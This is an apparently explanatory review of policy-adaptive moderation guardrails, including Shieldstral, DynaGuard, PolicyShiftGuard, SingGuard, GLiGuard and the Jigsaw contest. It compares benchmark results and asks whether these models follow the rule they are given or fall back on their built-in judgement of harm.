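> Instruction: Judge posts on a forum for players of this game. Apply a moderate standard. Query: Does this post explain how to cheat in the game? Document: "You can see through walls on this map if you swap the texture file before the match loads."

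Shieldstral compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as ShieldGemma does, and flags the post if "yes" gets at least half of their combined probability. It does not generate reasoning. The operator asks a separate question for each rule.

The training set has about 54.1 million examples. Most come from public datasets, which the researchers converted to the three-field format. They often paired the same text with several questions, so a violent threat, for example, gets "yes" for violence and "no" for fraud. They also had an LLM rewrite harmless texts to contain one kind of harm but not a closely related one, and paired each rewrite with questions about both. These rewrites supplied 4.4 million examples.

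As in CoPE's training, the text stays the same while the correct answer changes, so a model that ignores the question makes errors. But CoPE's examples vary the definition of a single harm, while Shieldstral's mostly switch between harms. Shieldstral may therefore be better at telling fraud from hacking than at applying an unusual definition of hate speech. The instruction field mentions strictness, but the researchers set it by dataset, with strict wording for attempts to trick chatbots and lenient wording for dialogue quality. The model could have learned to associate "strict" with a kind of text instead of with a lower threshold.

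Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 84.9% on public text safety benchmarks, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is almost seven times larger. The researchers also tested adaptability on 52 types of harm, grouped differently from those in training. In this test, the model answers the same question about two texts that contain related harms, so a model that only detects harm in general gets one of them wrong. Shieldstral scored 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1%.

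LLMs wrote these texts and checked the labels, some of which are debatable. In one published example, a text about a kidnapping is labeled "no" for whether it describes any deliberate physical harm, even though the researchers' own list puts kidnapping under physical harm.

On a separate validation set, the base model never flagged a violation, so its F1 was 0%. Training on public datasets raised this to 61.1%, and adding the rewritten texts raised it to 84.4%. The base model's accuracy implies that about 62% of the items were violations, so flagging everything would have given an F1 of 77%, which only the model trained with the rewritten texts exceeded.

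ShieldGemma is also hard to classify by the adaptability test. OpenAI calls both it and Llama Guard "prebaked", whereas Calvi and colleagues list ShieldGemma as adaptive because operators can replace the definition in its prompt. ShieldGemma scored 94% on property crime and 97% on privacy violations, although neither is among its six types of harm. It scored 38% on DynaBench, where most rules concern business matters. It seems able to apply a new definition as long as the definition describes a harm.

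### Developers' own tests

Most of these results come from tests the developers wrote themselves, often with data from the same source as the training examples, which tends to favour their own models. On Meta's test of user messages, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.764. On OpenAI's dataset, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher than Llama Guard, 0.856 to 0.847. Google acknowledges that its comparison of ShieldGemma with GPT-4 by type of harm was less favourable to GPT-4, which had not been trained on similar data. CoPE's four-point lead over GPT-4o on hate speech disappeared on the Ethos dataset.

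Outside benchmarks are more independent, but most have one set of labels based on a common idea of harm, so a guardrail can do well on them with built-in judgement alone. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Shieldstral and similar models may score well because their own judgement happens to match the operator's rules, then fail when the rules differ. Ponak considers it an open question how faithfully any of these models follows the policy it receives. In ROOST's own testing, Shieldstral did better with detailed, explicit policies than with short ones, so an operator who reduces a rule to a brief question may get worse results.

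## Tests that change the rule and keep the content

A guardrail can score well on a safety benchmark without using the policy it receives, because its built-in judgement may already match the labels. Ponak notes that evaluations of the same model can therefore lead to different conclusions, depending on whether they test harm detection or rule-following.

A rule-change test separates the two. Suppose a guardrail judges the tip about seeing through walls twice, once under "Posts may not explain how to cheat" and once under "Posts may not sell cheating software". The tip breaks only the first rule, and the guardrail passes only if it gets both verdicts right. A model that ignores the rule gives the same answer twice, so it is right half the time but never passes. Random guessing would pass 25% of such pairs, so a score well below that suggests that the verdicts depend mainly on the content.

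Ordinary accuracy can hide this failure. A model that gets 70% of its verdicts right may get both verdicts right in as few as 40% of the pairs (if no pair contains two errors) or as many as 70% (if every pair with an error contains two).

The adaptability test in *Shieldstral* keeps the question and changes the text, so it doesn't measure whether a model adjusts its verdict when the rule changes. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) edits the rules in a small test on the actions of AI agents. One of its model's two outputs was right under both versions of the rule in 21 of 30 cases.

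### Deleting the broken rule

The simplest change to a policy is to remove a rule. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took content that broke one or more rules in a policy and deleted only those rules, which changes the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". In DynaBench's gym example, deleting the rule on members' appointments would make the chatbot's reply acceptable.

| Model | Kind | Verdicts that changed to "safe" |
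|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Prompted general | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | Prompted general | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | Policy-adaptive | 36% |

DynaGuard-8B did worst, although its developers had trained it on 40,000 policies. When the researchers deleted every rule, however, all three models mostly answered "safe", and their F1 scores fell below 6%. DynaGuard seems to need some rules in its input before it flags anything, but those rules often don't have to include the one that the content breaks.

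A model that rarely flags anything could look good on this test, because it would call most of the content safe with or without the rule. The researchers do not say how they counted cases that a model had already judged safe, but other figures in the paper help show how many violations a model catches. The F1 scores for this experiment match the paper's main results on a modified version of DynaBench. On that set, the reported accuracy and F1 imply that Qwen3-4B correctly flagged about 7% of all items. A smaller version of DynaGuard correctly flagged 23%, so at least 23% of the items were violations, and Qwen3-4B caught at most about 30% of them.

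Qwen3-4B had therefore judged at least 70% of the violations safe before the researchers deleted anything. If they had counted those cases as successes, its score should have been at least 70%, and if they had counted them as failures, at most 30%. It scored 64%, so they probably counted only the cases that each model had flagged at first.

That would leave few cases for Qwen3-4B, about 37 if the modified set has the same 543 examples as DynaBench, and they may be the clearest ones. The version with reasoning is a better comparison. It correctly flagged slightly more items than DynaGuard-8B (21% against 18%) and still withdrew its flags far more often, so rare flagging doesn't explain the gap between them.

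The way the modified set was built distorts some of the paper's accuracy figures. The researchers shuffled the rules in half of the examples and deleted the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe ones. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.9% on the original set to 63.1% on the modified one, probably because more of the correct answers were now "safe", which was already its usual answer. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.5%.

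### Reordering the rules

Li and colleagues also reordered the rules without changing their content, which should leave every verdict the same. They used GuardSet-X, a benchmark in which a single rule decides each case.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Verdict consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
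| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B lost the most accuracy, 7.4 points, but this result is less damaging than the deletion test result. Even after reordering, it was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-4B without reasoning, and its verdicts were more consistent. Reasoning kept accuracy steady for Qwen3-4B but not for GuardReasoner-3B, a guardrail trained to write out its reasoning, which was the least consistent of the four.

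Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training has "eroded" an ability that ordinary models keep. Their tests can't establish this for DynaGuard-8B because they don't include Qwen3-8B, the model it was fine-tuned from. A smaller model from the same family is only a rough substitute.

### The rival model

The researchers also built a competitor to DynaGuard, Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), on Qwen3-4B. To save time, LPG replaces written reasoning with ten internal steps. At each step, it feeds a vector from its last layer back in as the next input, without turning it into text. Four steps cover the user's intent and six cover the relevant rules. LPG then answers "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the broken rules.

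LPG learns to match the internal state of a model that has written out its full reasoning. Its 40,000 training examples come with freshly mixed lists of rules, so it cannot rely on a rule's position.

| Model | Accuracy on GuardSet-X | Accuracy on modified DynaBench | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPG | 96.9% | 72.2% | 0.7 seconds |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 1.3 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 65.0% | 8.4 seconds |

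LPG is fast, but nearly all of its lead over DynaGuard-8B comes from GuardSet-X, and LPG had trained on other examples from that benchmark. On the modified DynaBench, which includes cases with deleted rules, the two models score almost the same. The paper doesn't separately report how often LPG stops flagging content once the rule it violates is deleted. LPG's unsafe training examples always include the violated rule, so they don't directly train the model for cases where that rule is missing.

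### One image under several policies

Li and colleagues only removed rules. Song and colleagues tested changes in both directions, using images and a score that requires both verdicts to be right. Their benchmark has 28 policies in seven categories. In the cultural and religious sensitivity category, a policy based on halal and kosher rules blocks pork and alcohol but allows beef, while a policy for Hindu audiences blocks beef but allows pork and alcohol. The first policy should therefore allow a photo of a steak, and the second should block it. In the privacy category, a social media policy blocks photos of passports, while a bank's identity check blocks any image that doesn't show an identity document or bank card.

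To label the images, three AI models answered factual questions about each one, such as whether it showed beef. A program then applied each policy's conditions to the majority answers. Those answers are the same under every policy, so when an image's label changes between two policies, the policy is the only cause. People who judged samples of the benchmark agreed with 88% to 90% of its labels, so even a careful reader of the policies would not get a perfect score.

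For each image and category, the researchers take every pair of policies that require different verdicts and calculate

score = pairs with both verdicts right / all such pairs,

then average over all the images and categories. Suppose three policies block a photo and two allow it, which makes six pairs. A model that wrongly allows the photo under one of the three blocking policies is right about four policies out of five and four pairs out of six. A model that blocks it every time is right about three policies out of five, but scores zero.

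| Model | Kind | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Fixed-taxonomy | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | Fixed-taxonomy | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| QwenGuard-7B | Fixed-taxonomy | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Prompted general | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Prompted general | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompted general | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted general | 57.8 | 45.5 |
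| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted general | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | Policy-adaptive | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | Policy-adaptive | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, yet it got hardly any of the pairs right. About half of the test items break the policy, so blocking everything would give an F1 of about 67. The six existing guardrails the researchers tested all had paired scores of 11 or lower, well below the 25 expected from random guessing. Their verdicts must have depended far more on the image than on the policy.

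Larger general models did better, as the two versions of Qwen2.5-VL show. Reasoning also helped. It raised the paired score of another general model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased the time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds.

### Training on matched pairs

PolicyShiftGuard is Song and colleagues' own model, trained from Qwen2.5-VL in two stages. In the first, it learns from images paired with policies in random order. In the second, it sees the same image under a policy that blocks it and a policy that allows it. Part of the training loss compares the two:

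pair loss = max(0, *m* − [*s*(blocking policy) − *s*(permitting policy)]).

Here *s* is the model's score for blocking the image, and *m* is a fixed margin. The loss is zero only when the score under the blocking policy is at least *m* higher than the score under the other policy. A model that ignores the policy gives the image the same score both times, so its loss is always *m*.

When the researchers left out this comparison but kept the other parts of the loss, the larger model's F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, so more examples alone were not enough. The second stage raised the paired score from 57.5 to 70.4 on policies kept out of training, but lowered it from 83.1 to 73.8 on familiar kinds of policy. The average rose by only about two points, so most of the improvement over the untrained model's 4.8 came from the first stage.

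The policies kept out of training mostly recombine conditions from the training policies, such as a ban on alcohol. They also list what to block and allow in a fixed format. The results are good evidence that the model can apply new combinations of clear conditions, but real policies often require more judgement.

### Training under one policy

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B without such variety, using a single policy, and then tested it under five, from L1, which allows everything, to L5, which bans even a kiss. The test images came in 62 pairs, each with a harmful image and a nearly identical version from which an image editor had removed the harmful part.

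| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned under L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned under L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuned under L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The scores are F1, except under L1, where no image is a violation and the researchers used accuracy.

The dramatic results in the L1 row are not very informative, because every correct answer under L1 is "safe" and the model learned to give that answer every time. The L5 row is more informative. Under L1, the model trained on L5 still flagged 59% of the images, the same share that L5 forbids, as we would expect if it were still applying L5. However, the untrained model already flagged 53%, and the test set is so small that the difference is only about eight images. Fine-tuning under L4 had a larger effect, lowering F1 under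 L5 by 12 points.

Reinforcement learning did less harm, which the researchers count as an advantage, but it also taught the model less. Training under L5 raised F1 under that policy by only 2.5 points with reinforcement learning, compared with 14 with ordinary fine-tuning.

Piao and colleagues then compared existing guardrails on the same five policies. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no moderation training, averaged 48.7. QwenGuard-7B, trained on a taxonomy of nine categories, averaged 32.8, and Llama Guard averaged 22.7. On the benchmark for its own taxonomy, QwenGuard scored 84.6, compared with 57.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. QwenGuard had also lost some general ability, returning a safety assessment when asked how many cars were approaching in a street photo.

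The researchers' own model, SafeGuard-VL, averaged 45.6 after reinforcement learning on existing data and 49.4 when they trained it on pairs of original and edited images. The higher score is less than a point above the untrained model's, too small a difference to mean much on a test of this size.

### Editing rules and recomputing labels

Building training data with matched verdicts takes a lot of work if people must relabel every text under every policy. *SingGuard*, from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a way to automate this. The developers start with labelled content and edit the rule that applies to it. They may widen or narrow the rule, add an exemption, or change what evidence or intent it requires. They then recompute the label under the edited policy.

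Suppose the game forum bans cheating tips. If it adds an exemption for tips sent privately to the developers, a private bug report is no longer a violation. If it instead bans any mention of cheating, a complaint about cheaters becomes a violation. SingGuard's data also includes edits that leave the label unchanged, so reversing the verdict after every edit would produce errors.

An LLM also writes new rules outside the original taxonomy, for example on health or legal advice. Other models check that each rule is general, doesn't duplicate an existing one and applies to the content. The developers also vary the policy they show the model, using the full list of rules, part of it, a single rule or a reworded version. They discard examples whose label and rule don't match, or send them back for revision.

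The developers tested the model on added and removed rules using 2,000 items in four equal groups. A model that always followed the default taxonomy would score 100% on the two groups whose labels stay the same and 0% on the two whose labels change.

| Model | Stays unsafe | Stays safe | Unsafe becomes safe | Safe becomes unsafe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.4% | 94.4% | 73.8% | 38.0% | 64.7% |
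| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 64.8% | 93.2% | 73.6% | 51.8% | 70.9% |
| SingGuard, fast | 76.4% | 89.2% | 68.0% | 54.2% | 72.0% |
| SingGuard, with reasoning | 75.8% | 91.6% | 72.2% | 57.0% | 74.2% |

SingGuard improved on Qwen3-VL-8B only on content that it should flag. On content that a new rule forbids, its accuracy was 57%, compared with 38% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but it was slightly less accurate on content that the policy no longer forbids. Across the four groups, SingGuard with reasoning flagged 66% of the violations, compared with 45% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and wrongly flagged 18% of the allowed content, compared with 16%. A general tendency to flag more could explain some of the gains, but flagging more of everything would probably have added many more false flags.

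SingGuard still missed 43% of the content that only a new rule forbids. The larger general model with reasoning came within about three points of SingGuard's average without any moderation training. Since SingGuard's developers built the test by much the same method as the training data, other operators' rules may be harder. The test also scores each group separately, so it doesn't show how often the model would judge the same item correctly both before and after a rule change.

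### Whether specialised training weakens rule-following

Guardrails trained on a fixed taxonomy give the clearest evidence that such training can hurt performance when the rules change. Under Piao and colleagues' five policies, QwenGuard averaged 16 points lower than a general model with no moderation training. On SingGuard's test, GuardReasoner-VL averaged 61.2%, below the 64.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

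Developers of policy-adaptive guardrails report large gains, mostly on their own tests. Two results on other teams' tests help check those gains. Song and colleagues ran PolicyShiftGuard-7B on the benchmark by Piao and colleagues, where it averaged 61.7, against 48.7 for the general model it was trained from. They also ran SafeGuard-VL on their own benchmark. Its paired score was 4.0, slightly below the untrained model's 4.8, although its F1 more than doubled. Training made SafeGuard-VL better at finding harmful images but no better at following the policy.

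The difference probably comes from the training data. PolicyShiftGuard was trained on the same images under policies that required opposite verdicts, and CoPE's contradictory examples use the same principle. SafeGuard-VL's training relied on existing image labels. DynaGuard was trained on far more policies than either image model, but its data did not systematically pair the same content with policies that required opposite verdicts. This may be why it often kept flagging content after the rule it broke was removed.

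A weakness of this kind matters most when an operator relaxes a policy. On the modified DynaBench, DynaGuard-8B was still more accurate overall than Qwen3-4B with reasoning, 71.8% to 65.0%, so it may be the better choice while the rules stay in force. But if the game forum lifts its ban on cheating tips, DynaGuard may keep flagging them. The forum can check this without new labels by deleting the old rule and running some previously flagged tips through the guardrail again. Any tip that broke no other rule should now pass.

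## Encoders that are given the rule text

The rule-change tests used only LLMs. An ordinary encoder classifier would fail every such test because it never receives the rule. Hoover and colleagues go further and mark encoder classifiers as unable to handle new policies in a table comparing types of guardrail. But they describe testing only LLMs, so the table may only reflect how developers usually build encoder classifiers.

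The encoder architecture can process a rule along with a post. BERT, for example, is designed to accept two texts at once, with a marker between them. If one text is the rule and the other is the post, each layer recomputes every vector using both, so the vector for "walls" in the cheating tip can reflect the word "cheat" in the rule. The encoder then computes *f*(*x*, *p*), so the disagreement bound no longer limits it.

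### Rules as hypotheses

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, used it to classify texts under labels a model had never trained on. The text is the premise, and the label becomes a hypothesis such as "this text is about sports". For the game forum, the hypothesis could be "This post explains how to cheat in the game", and the forum would flag any post that implies it.

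Yin and colleagues tested BERT on Yahoo questions spread evenly across ten topics. They trained it on labelled questions from five topics and tested it on all ten, then swapped the two sets of five and repeated the experiment. Each set therefore has one score with training examples and one without.

| Topics tested | BERT, with examples | BERT, without | BERT with entailment training, with examples | BERT with entailment training, without |
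|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society, health, computers, business, family | 72.6% | 34.9% | 70.9% | 45.3% |
| Science, education, sports, entertainment, politics | 80.6% | 44.3% | 77.3% | 52.1% |

Both versions received the label as text, and both did much better than the 10% expected from guessing, even on topics without training examples. So an encoder can make some use of a label it has never trained on. Plain BERT still scored about 37 points lower without examples. Training it first on a general entailment dataset reduced the drop to about 25 points. Some of the remaining drop may come from the set-up, in which the model had to choose a single answer from a mix of new and familiar topics.

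A combination of entailment models with no training on any of the topics scored 48.4% when the hypothesis contained the topic's name, but only 26.0% when it contained a dictionary definition instead. The definition of sports, for example, was "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition". This suggests that encoders may also struggle with written moderation rules, which look more like definitions than one-word labels, although the definitions were stilted and the models are from 2019.

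Goldzycher and Schneider (2022), in *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, applied the method to HateCheck, the hand-written test of hateful posts and harmless lookalikes. Their model, BART-large, is an encoder-decoder trained on entailment but not on hate speech. With the hypothesis "That contains hate speech.", its accuracy was 79.4%. Two BERT classifiers fine-tuned on tweets scored 60.2% and 63.2%, below the 68.8% that a model would get by flagging everything.

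The results depended heavily on wording. "That is hateful." scored only 66.6%, so an operator who rephrased a rule could lose 13 points without intending to change what it meant. The model also misclassified several kinds of harmless post. Goldzycher and Schneider addressed this by having the model judge extra statements, such as "This text is about women.", and writing a program to combine the answers. If a post mentioned no protected group, the program cleared it.

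| Content | Accuracy, one hypothesis | Accuracy, with extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| Condemns hate speech and quotes it | 0% | 100% |
| Condemns hate speech without quotation marks | 0% | 8.5% |
| Abuses a person, but not as a member of a protected group | 7.7% | 78.5% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | 33.3% | 65.4% |
| Negates a hateful statement | 33.1% | 38.4% |
| Expresses hate with a slur | 85.4% | 72.9% |
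| All of HateCheck | 79.4% | 87.3% |

The zeros show that naming a rule is not enough to convey its exceptions. The hypothesis never stated an exception, so they do not show that the model is unable to apply one. The extra questions worked well where a simple test could identify the exception, although they also made the model miss more hate expressed with slurs. The researchers designed the questions around the model's failures on HateCheck, but the questions also raised accuracy on Ethos, a dataset of real comments, from 69.6% to 79.6%. A BERT classifier trained on Ethos scored 80.0%.

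Each question requires another pass through the model. At one question per rule, Bluesky's 177 rules would take 177 passes for every post.

### GLiGuard's single pass

Developers can reduce this computation by encoding the labels and the text separately and comparing the vectors. But *SCX Router* (2026), which describes a system for choosing a language model for each request, notes that this design allows little interaction between the words of the label and those of the text. Developers can also reduce computation by putting all the labels and the text into one input, as Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) did in *GLiGuard* with a chatbot guardrail built on the encoder DeBERTa.

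The input starts with the name of a task, such as harm classification, followed by its labels, each preceded by a marker. More tasks can follow, and the text to be judged comes last. Zaratiana and colleagues say the input can also include label descriptions, although their formula for it shows only names. The encoder processes everything together, so each marker's vector reflects its own label, the other labels and the text.

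A small network then turns each marker's vector *h*ᵢ into a raw score *s*ᵢ. Where several labels can apply at once, the probability for each is

*p*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*ᵢ)),

and the model assigns every label that reaches 0.5. In BERT's usual classification layer, each label has its own row of weights. Here the same network scores every label, so an operator could add "cheating tips" to the list without adding any weights.

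GLiGuard predicts whether a text is safe, whether the chatbot refused, which of 14 categories of harm apply, and which of 11 tricks the user tried. In the main tests, a text counted as unsafe if GLiGuard either labeled it unsafe or assigned it a category of harm.

| Model | Parameters | F1, user prompts | F1, chatbot replies | Time for 64 tokens | Time for 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
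| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 | 26 ms | 73 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 | | |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 89.4 | 69.3 | | |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 | 426 ms | 486 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 | | |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 | 85 ms | 314 ms |

GLiGuard came within two points of the best average on both prompts and replies, although the guardrails it was compared with are 23 to 90 times larger. It came that close on replies because of one of the four datasets, where it beat every other model by at least 14 points. On the other three it averaged 82.1, against 88.5 for WildGuard and 88.6 for Qwen3Guard. It was weakest on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, scoring 74.3 against WildGuard's 94.7.

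GLiGuard was up to 17 times faster than Qwen3Guard, partly because Qwen3Guard generates several tokens for each verdict. ShieldGemma generates a single token, and GLiGuard was only three to four times faster than ShieldGemma on the shortest and longest texts, despite being 90 times smaller.

None of these results shows whether GLiGuard can apply a new rule. The researchers trained it on WildGuard's training data, with harm categories and tricks labelled by GPT-4.1, and tested it only on harm benchmarks. During training they shuffled the labels and dropped each one 15% of the time. As with Llama Guard, this teaches the model to work with part of a list, but every label still comes from the same taxonomy. Zaratiana and colleagues leave tests on other sets of labels to future work.

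In the error analysis, GLiGuard flagged "I can also charge people for a newsletter?" as non-violent crime, apparently because of the word "charge". This gives some reason to doubt that it can apply custom labels, since a model that relies on trigger words learned in training would have none for a label such as "cheating tips".

### Rule By Example

*Rule By Example* (Clarke, Hall and colleagues, 2023) represents rules by examples instead of their wording. The rules are keyword patterns, such as one that matches any text containing "women" and either "hate" or "loathe". Each rule comes with at least one example post that it correctly catches.

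The system first finds the rules that match a new post. One BERT-like encoder turns the examples for those rules into a vector, and a second encoder does the same for the post. If no rule matches, the system uses examples chosen at random. It then measures the distance *D* between the two vectors, which is small when they point in similar directions. Training reduces

loss = ½[*Y D*² + (1 − *Y*) max(0, *m* − *D*)²],

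where *Y* is 1 for a hateful post and 0 for a harmless one, and *m* is a fixed margin. This pulls hateful posts toward the examples and pushes harmless posts at least *m* away. A harmless post that happens to contain a listed word can therefore end up far from the rule's examples. When the system flags a post, it can also show the moderator the closest example and its rule.

On three hate speech datasets, the best version reached F1 scores of 0.84, 0.60 and 0.48. Fine-tuning the same kind of encoder as an ordinary classifier gave 0.82, 0.58 and 0.46, so including the rules raised F1 by only about 0.02 on each dataset.

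Clarke and colleagues write that a moderator can add a rule and one example without retraining, but they do not test this separately. In one set of experiments, they used a general list of 2,957 hate terms that did not come from the test datasets, but the model had trained with that list on labelled posts from each dataset, and all the rules concerned hate. The second encoder never receives the wording of a rule, so the game forum would have to exempt private bug reports through its choice of examples, as moderators do with Xiaohongshu's library of precedents.

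### The Jigsaw contest

In 2025, Jigsaw ran a machine-learning contest on Kaggle that came closer to testing new rules. Entrants received Reddit comments, each paired with a rule, and predicted the probability that the comment broke it. Some test rules were not in the training data. For each rule, Jigsaw also supplied examples of comments that broke it and comments that did not. The contest scored entries by AUC, on which random guessing gets 0.5.

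*Classifying Community Rule Violations with Transformers* (Patil, 2025) describes a simple entry that works like the entailment method. Patil joined the rule and the comment with a separator and fine-tuned DeBERTa on the pairs, without using the supplied examples. AUC on held-out comments ranged from 0.83 to 0.89, but these comments came under the same rules as the training data, so the scores don't measure performance on new rules.

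Generative LLMs took first, second and sixth place, according to hasibirok0, Kinosuke and kfsky (2025), who presented their fifteenth-placed system in *Jigsaw 15th Solution*. The ninth-placed team used DeBERTa, and both it and the third-placed team searched for similar text. Among the presenters' own models, the different types were close in performance.

| Model | Type | AUC | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
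| Qwen3-4B | LLM | 0.914 | 278 minutes |
| Gemma 2 2B | LLM used as a classifier | 0.906 | 90 minutes |
| DeBERTa | Encoder | 0.901 | 38 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LLM | 0.899 | 193 minutes |
| ModernBERT | Encoder | 0.889 | 30 minutes |
| E5 | Encoder, search only | 0.877 | 15 minutes |
| Seven models combined | Mixed | 0.927 | |

DeBERTa came within 0.013 of the best LLM in the table and slightly beat a larger one. But every model in the table except E5 had trained on the test file. That file contained labelled examples for each rule, including the new rules, though not the verdicts on the comments to be judged. These models had therefore already learned from examples of a rule before they judged comments under it. The presenters say that many teams trained this way, including those placed first and second.

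The results seem to depend mostly on the examples. E5 had no training for the task and only searched for similar text, yet it achieved about nine-tenths of Qwen3-4B's improvement over guessing. The presenters do not report a test without the rule text or one without the examples. The results are good evidence that an operator with labelled examples can adapt a small encoder to a new rule in under an hour, but weak evidence that the encoder can apply the rule from its wording.

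The contest also excluded the strongest LLMs. According to TheJoAI's *Jigsaw*, a copy of the task description, programs had to finish within 12 hours without internet access, so entrants could not send comments to a commercial model.

### Exceptions, conditions, length and counting

Exceptions are difficult even for large LLMs. In the benchmark *SafePyramid* (2026), nearly every model did worse when rules had exceptions and conditions than when each rule stood alone. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 54.2% on the main score. Goldzycher and Schneider made the closest measurement for encoders, but it covers exceptions that the model had not been told about. To test whether an encoder can follow a stated exception, one would write the exception into the hypothesis and check whether the verdict changes. Goldzycher and Schneider's model had trouble with negated statements in posts, which suggests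 that it might also misread "unless" or "not" in a rule.

Conditions can be easier to handle one at a time. On *SafePyramid*, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 23.6% when it judged a whole policy at once and 52.4% when it judged each rule separately. Entailment models already work rule by rule, and a program can combine their answers, as in the hate speech experiment. But someone has to translate the policy into questions and logic, and redo that work when the policy changes.

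A long policy may not fit in an encoder's input. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, far fewer than Bluesky's policy contains. ModernBERT accepts 8,192, which is enough for Bluesky's policy but not for Meta's. Hoover and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen3, an LLM, fell as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. None of the encoder studies here measures the effect of policy length.

They also don't test counting. Hoover and colleagues give "Use no more than three sentences in a response" as an example of a custom rule, and even their own LLM guardrail often got rules of this kind wrong. An operator can check such a rule with an ordinary program that counts sentences instead of a model.

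## Comparisons on live platform content

Most tests of rule-following use content that researchers wrote or selected, in which violations are far more common than on a real platform. For ModerationBench, Majumdar and colleagues collected 4,000 real Bluesky posts, many with images, in four groups of 1,000. They used the posts to compare Bluesky's own moderation system with general models given Bluesky's policy in the prompt.

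| Group | How the researchers chose the posts | Unsafe, according to the researchers | Labelled by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Sampled from everything posted | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Moderated | Labelled by Bluesky, spread evenly over nine labels | 83.7% | 100% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled, but very similar to the moderated posts | 34.6% | 0% |
| Safe | Posted by verified organisations | 0% | 0% |

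Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. None of them was a professional moderator. Like the models, they saw each post without the surrounding conversation.

### Results on random posts

The random posts are closest to what a moderator faces. Each model in the table received Bluesky's full policy.

| Moderator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
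|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini's F1 is almost three times that of Bluesky's system, which made no false flags but missed most of the violations. Gemma and Qwen, which anyone can download, also did much better than Bluesky's system.

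The researchers found 27 violations among the random posts, but the scores fit a slightly smaller test set of about 988 posts with 24 violations. On those numbers, Gemini flagged 29 posts, 16 of them correctly, and missed 8 violations. At the same rates, it would wrongly flag about 13,000 posts a day on a platform with a million daily posts.

With only 24 violations, the scores are imprecise. A recall of 16 in 24 has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 82%. For Bluesky's system, which caught 3 in 24, the interval is about 4% to 31%, so chance is unlikely to explain why Gemini found more. The four models each found 14 to 16 violations, too close to rank them by recall. They differ more in false flags, from 13 for Gemini to 31 for GPT-5.6.

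The labels are uncertain too. The two annotators initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the 27 they finally judged unsafe. If all 31 disagreements were about whether a post was safe, one annotator's first judgement differed from the final label each time, an average of at least 15 posts per annotator. Gemini's verdict differed from the final label on 21 posts, so in that case it did not do much worse than one person judging alone.

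The near-moderated posts allow a firmer comparison between models because about 350 of them are unsafe. F1 ranged from 0.77 for Qwen to 0.83 for Gemini. Bluesky's system scored zero, but only because the researchers had picked posts it had not labelled. On the moderated posts, all four models scored 0.92, hardly better than the 0.91 from flagging everything. None of the four flagged any of the safe posts.

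### What Bluesky's system does

Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, audited Bluesky's moderation system using its public log of labels from 2025. Bluesky sends images to Hive, whose classifier scores them for more than a hundred visual concepts. A program then applies labels when some of those scores reach fixed thresholds, such as 0.96 for self-harm. Half of all "porn" labels appeared within 5.5 seconds of the post. Human moderators label rude, intolerant and threatening posts, mostly after users report them, and the median delay for "rude" was 8.4 days.

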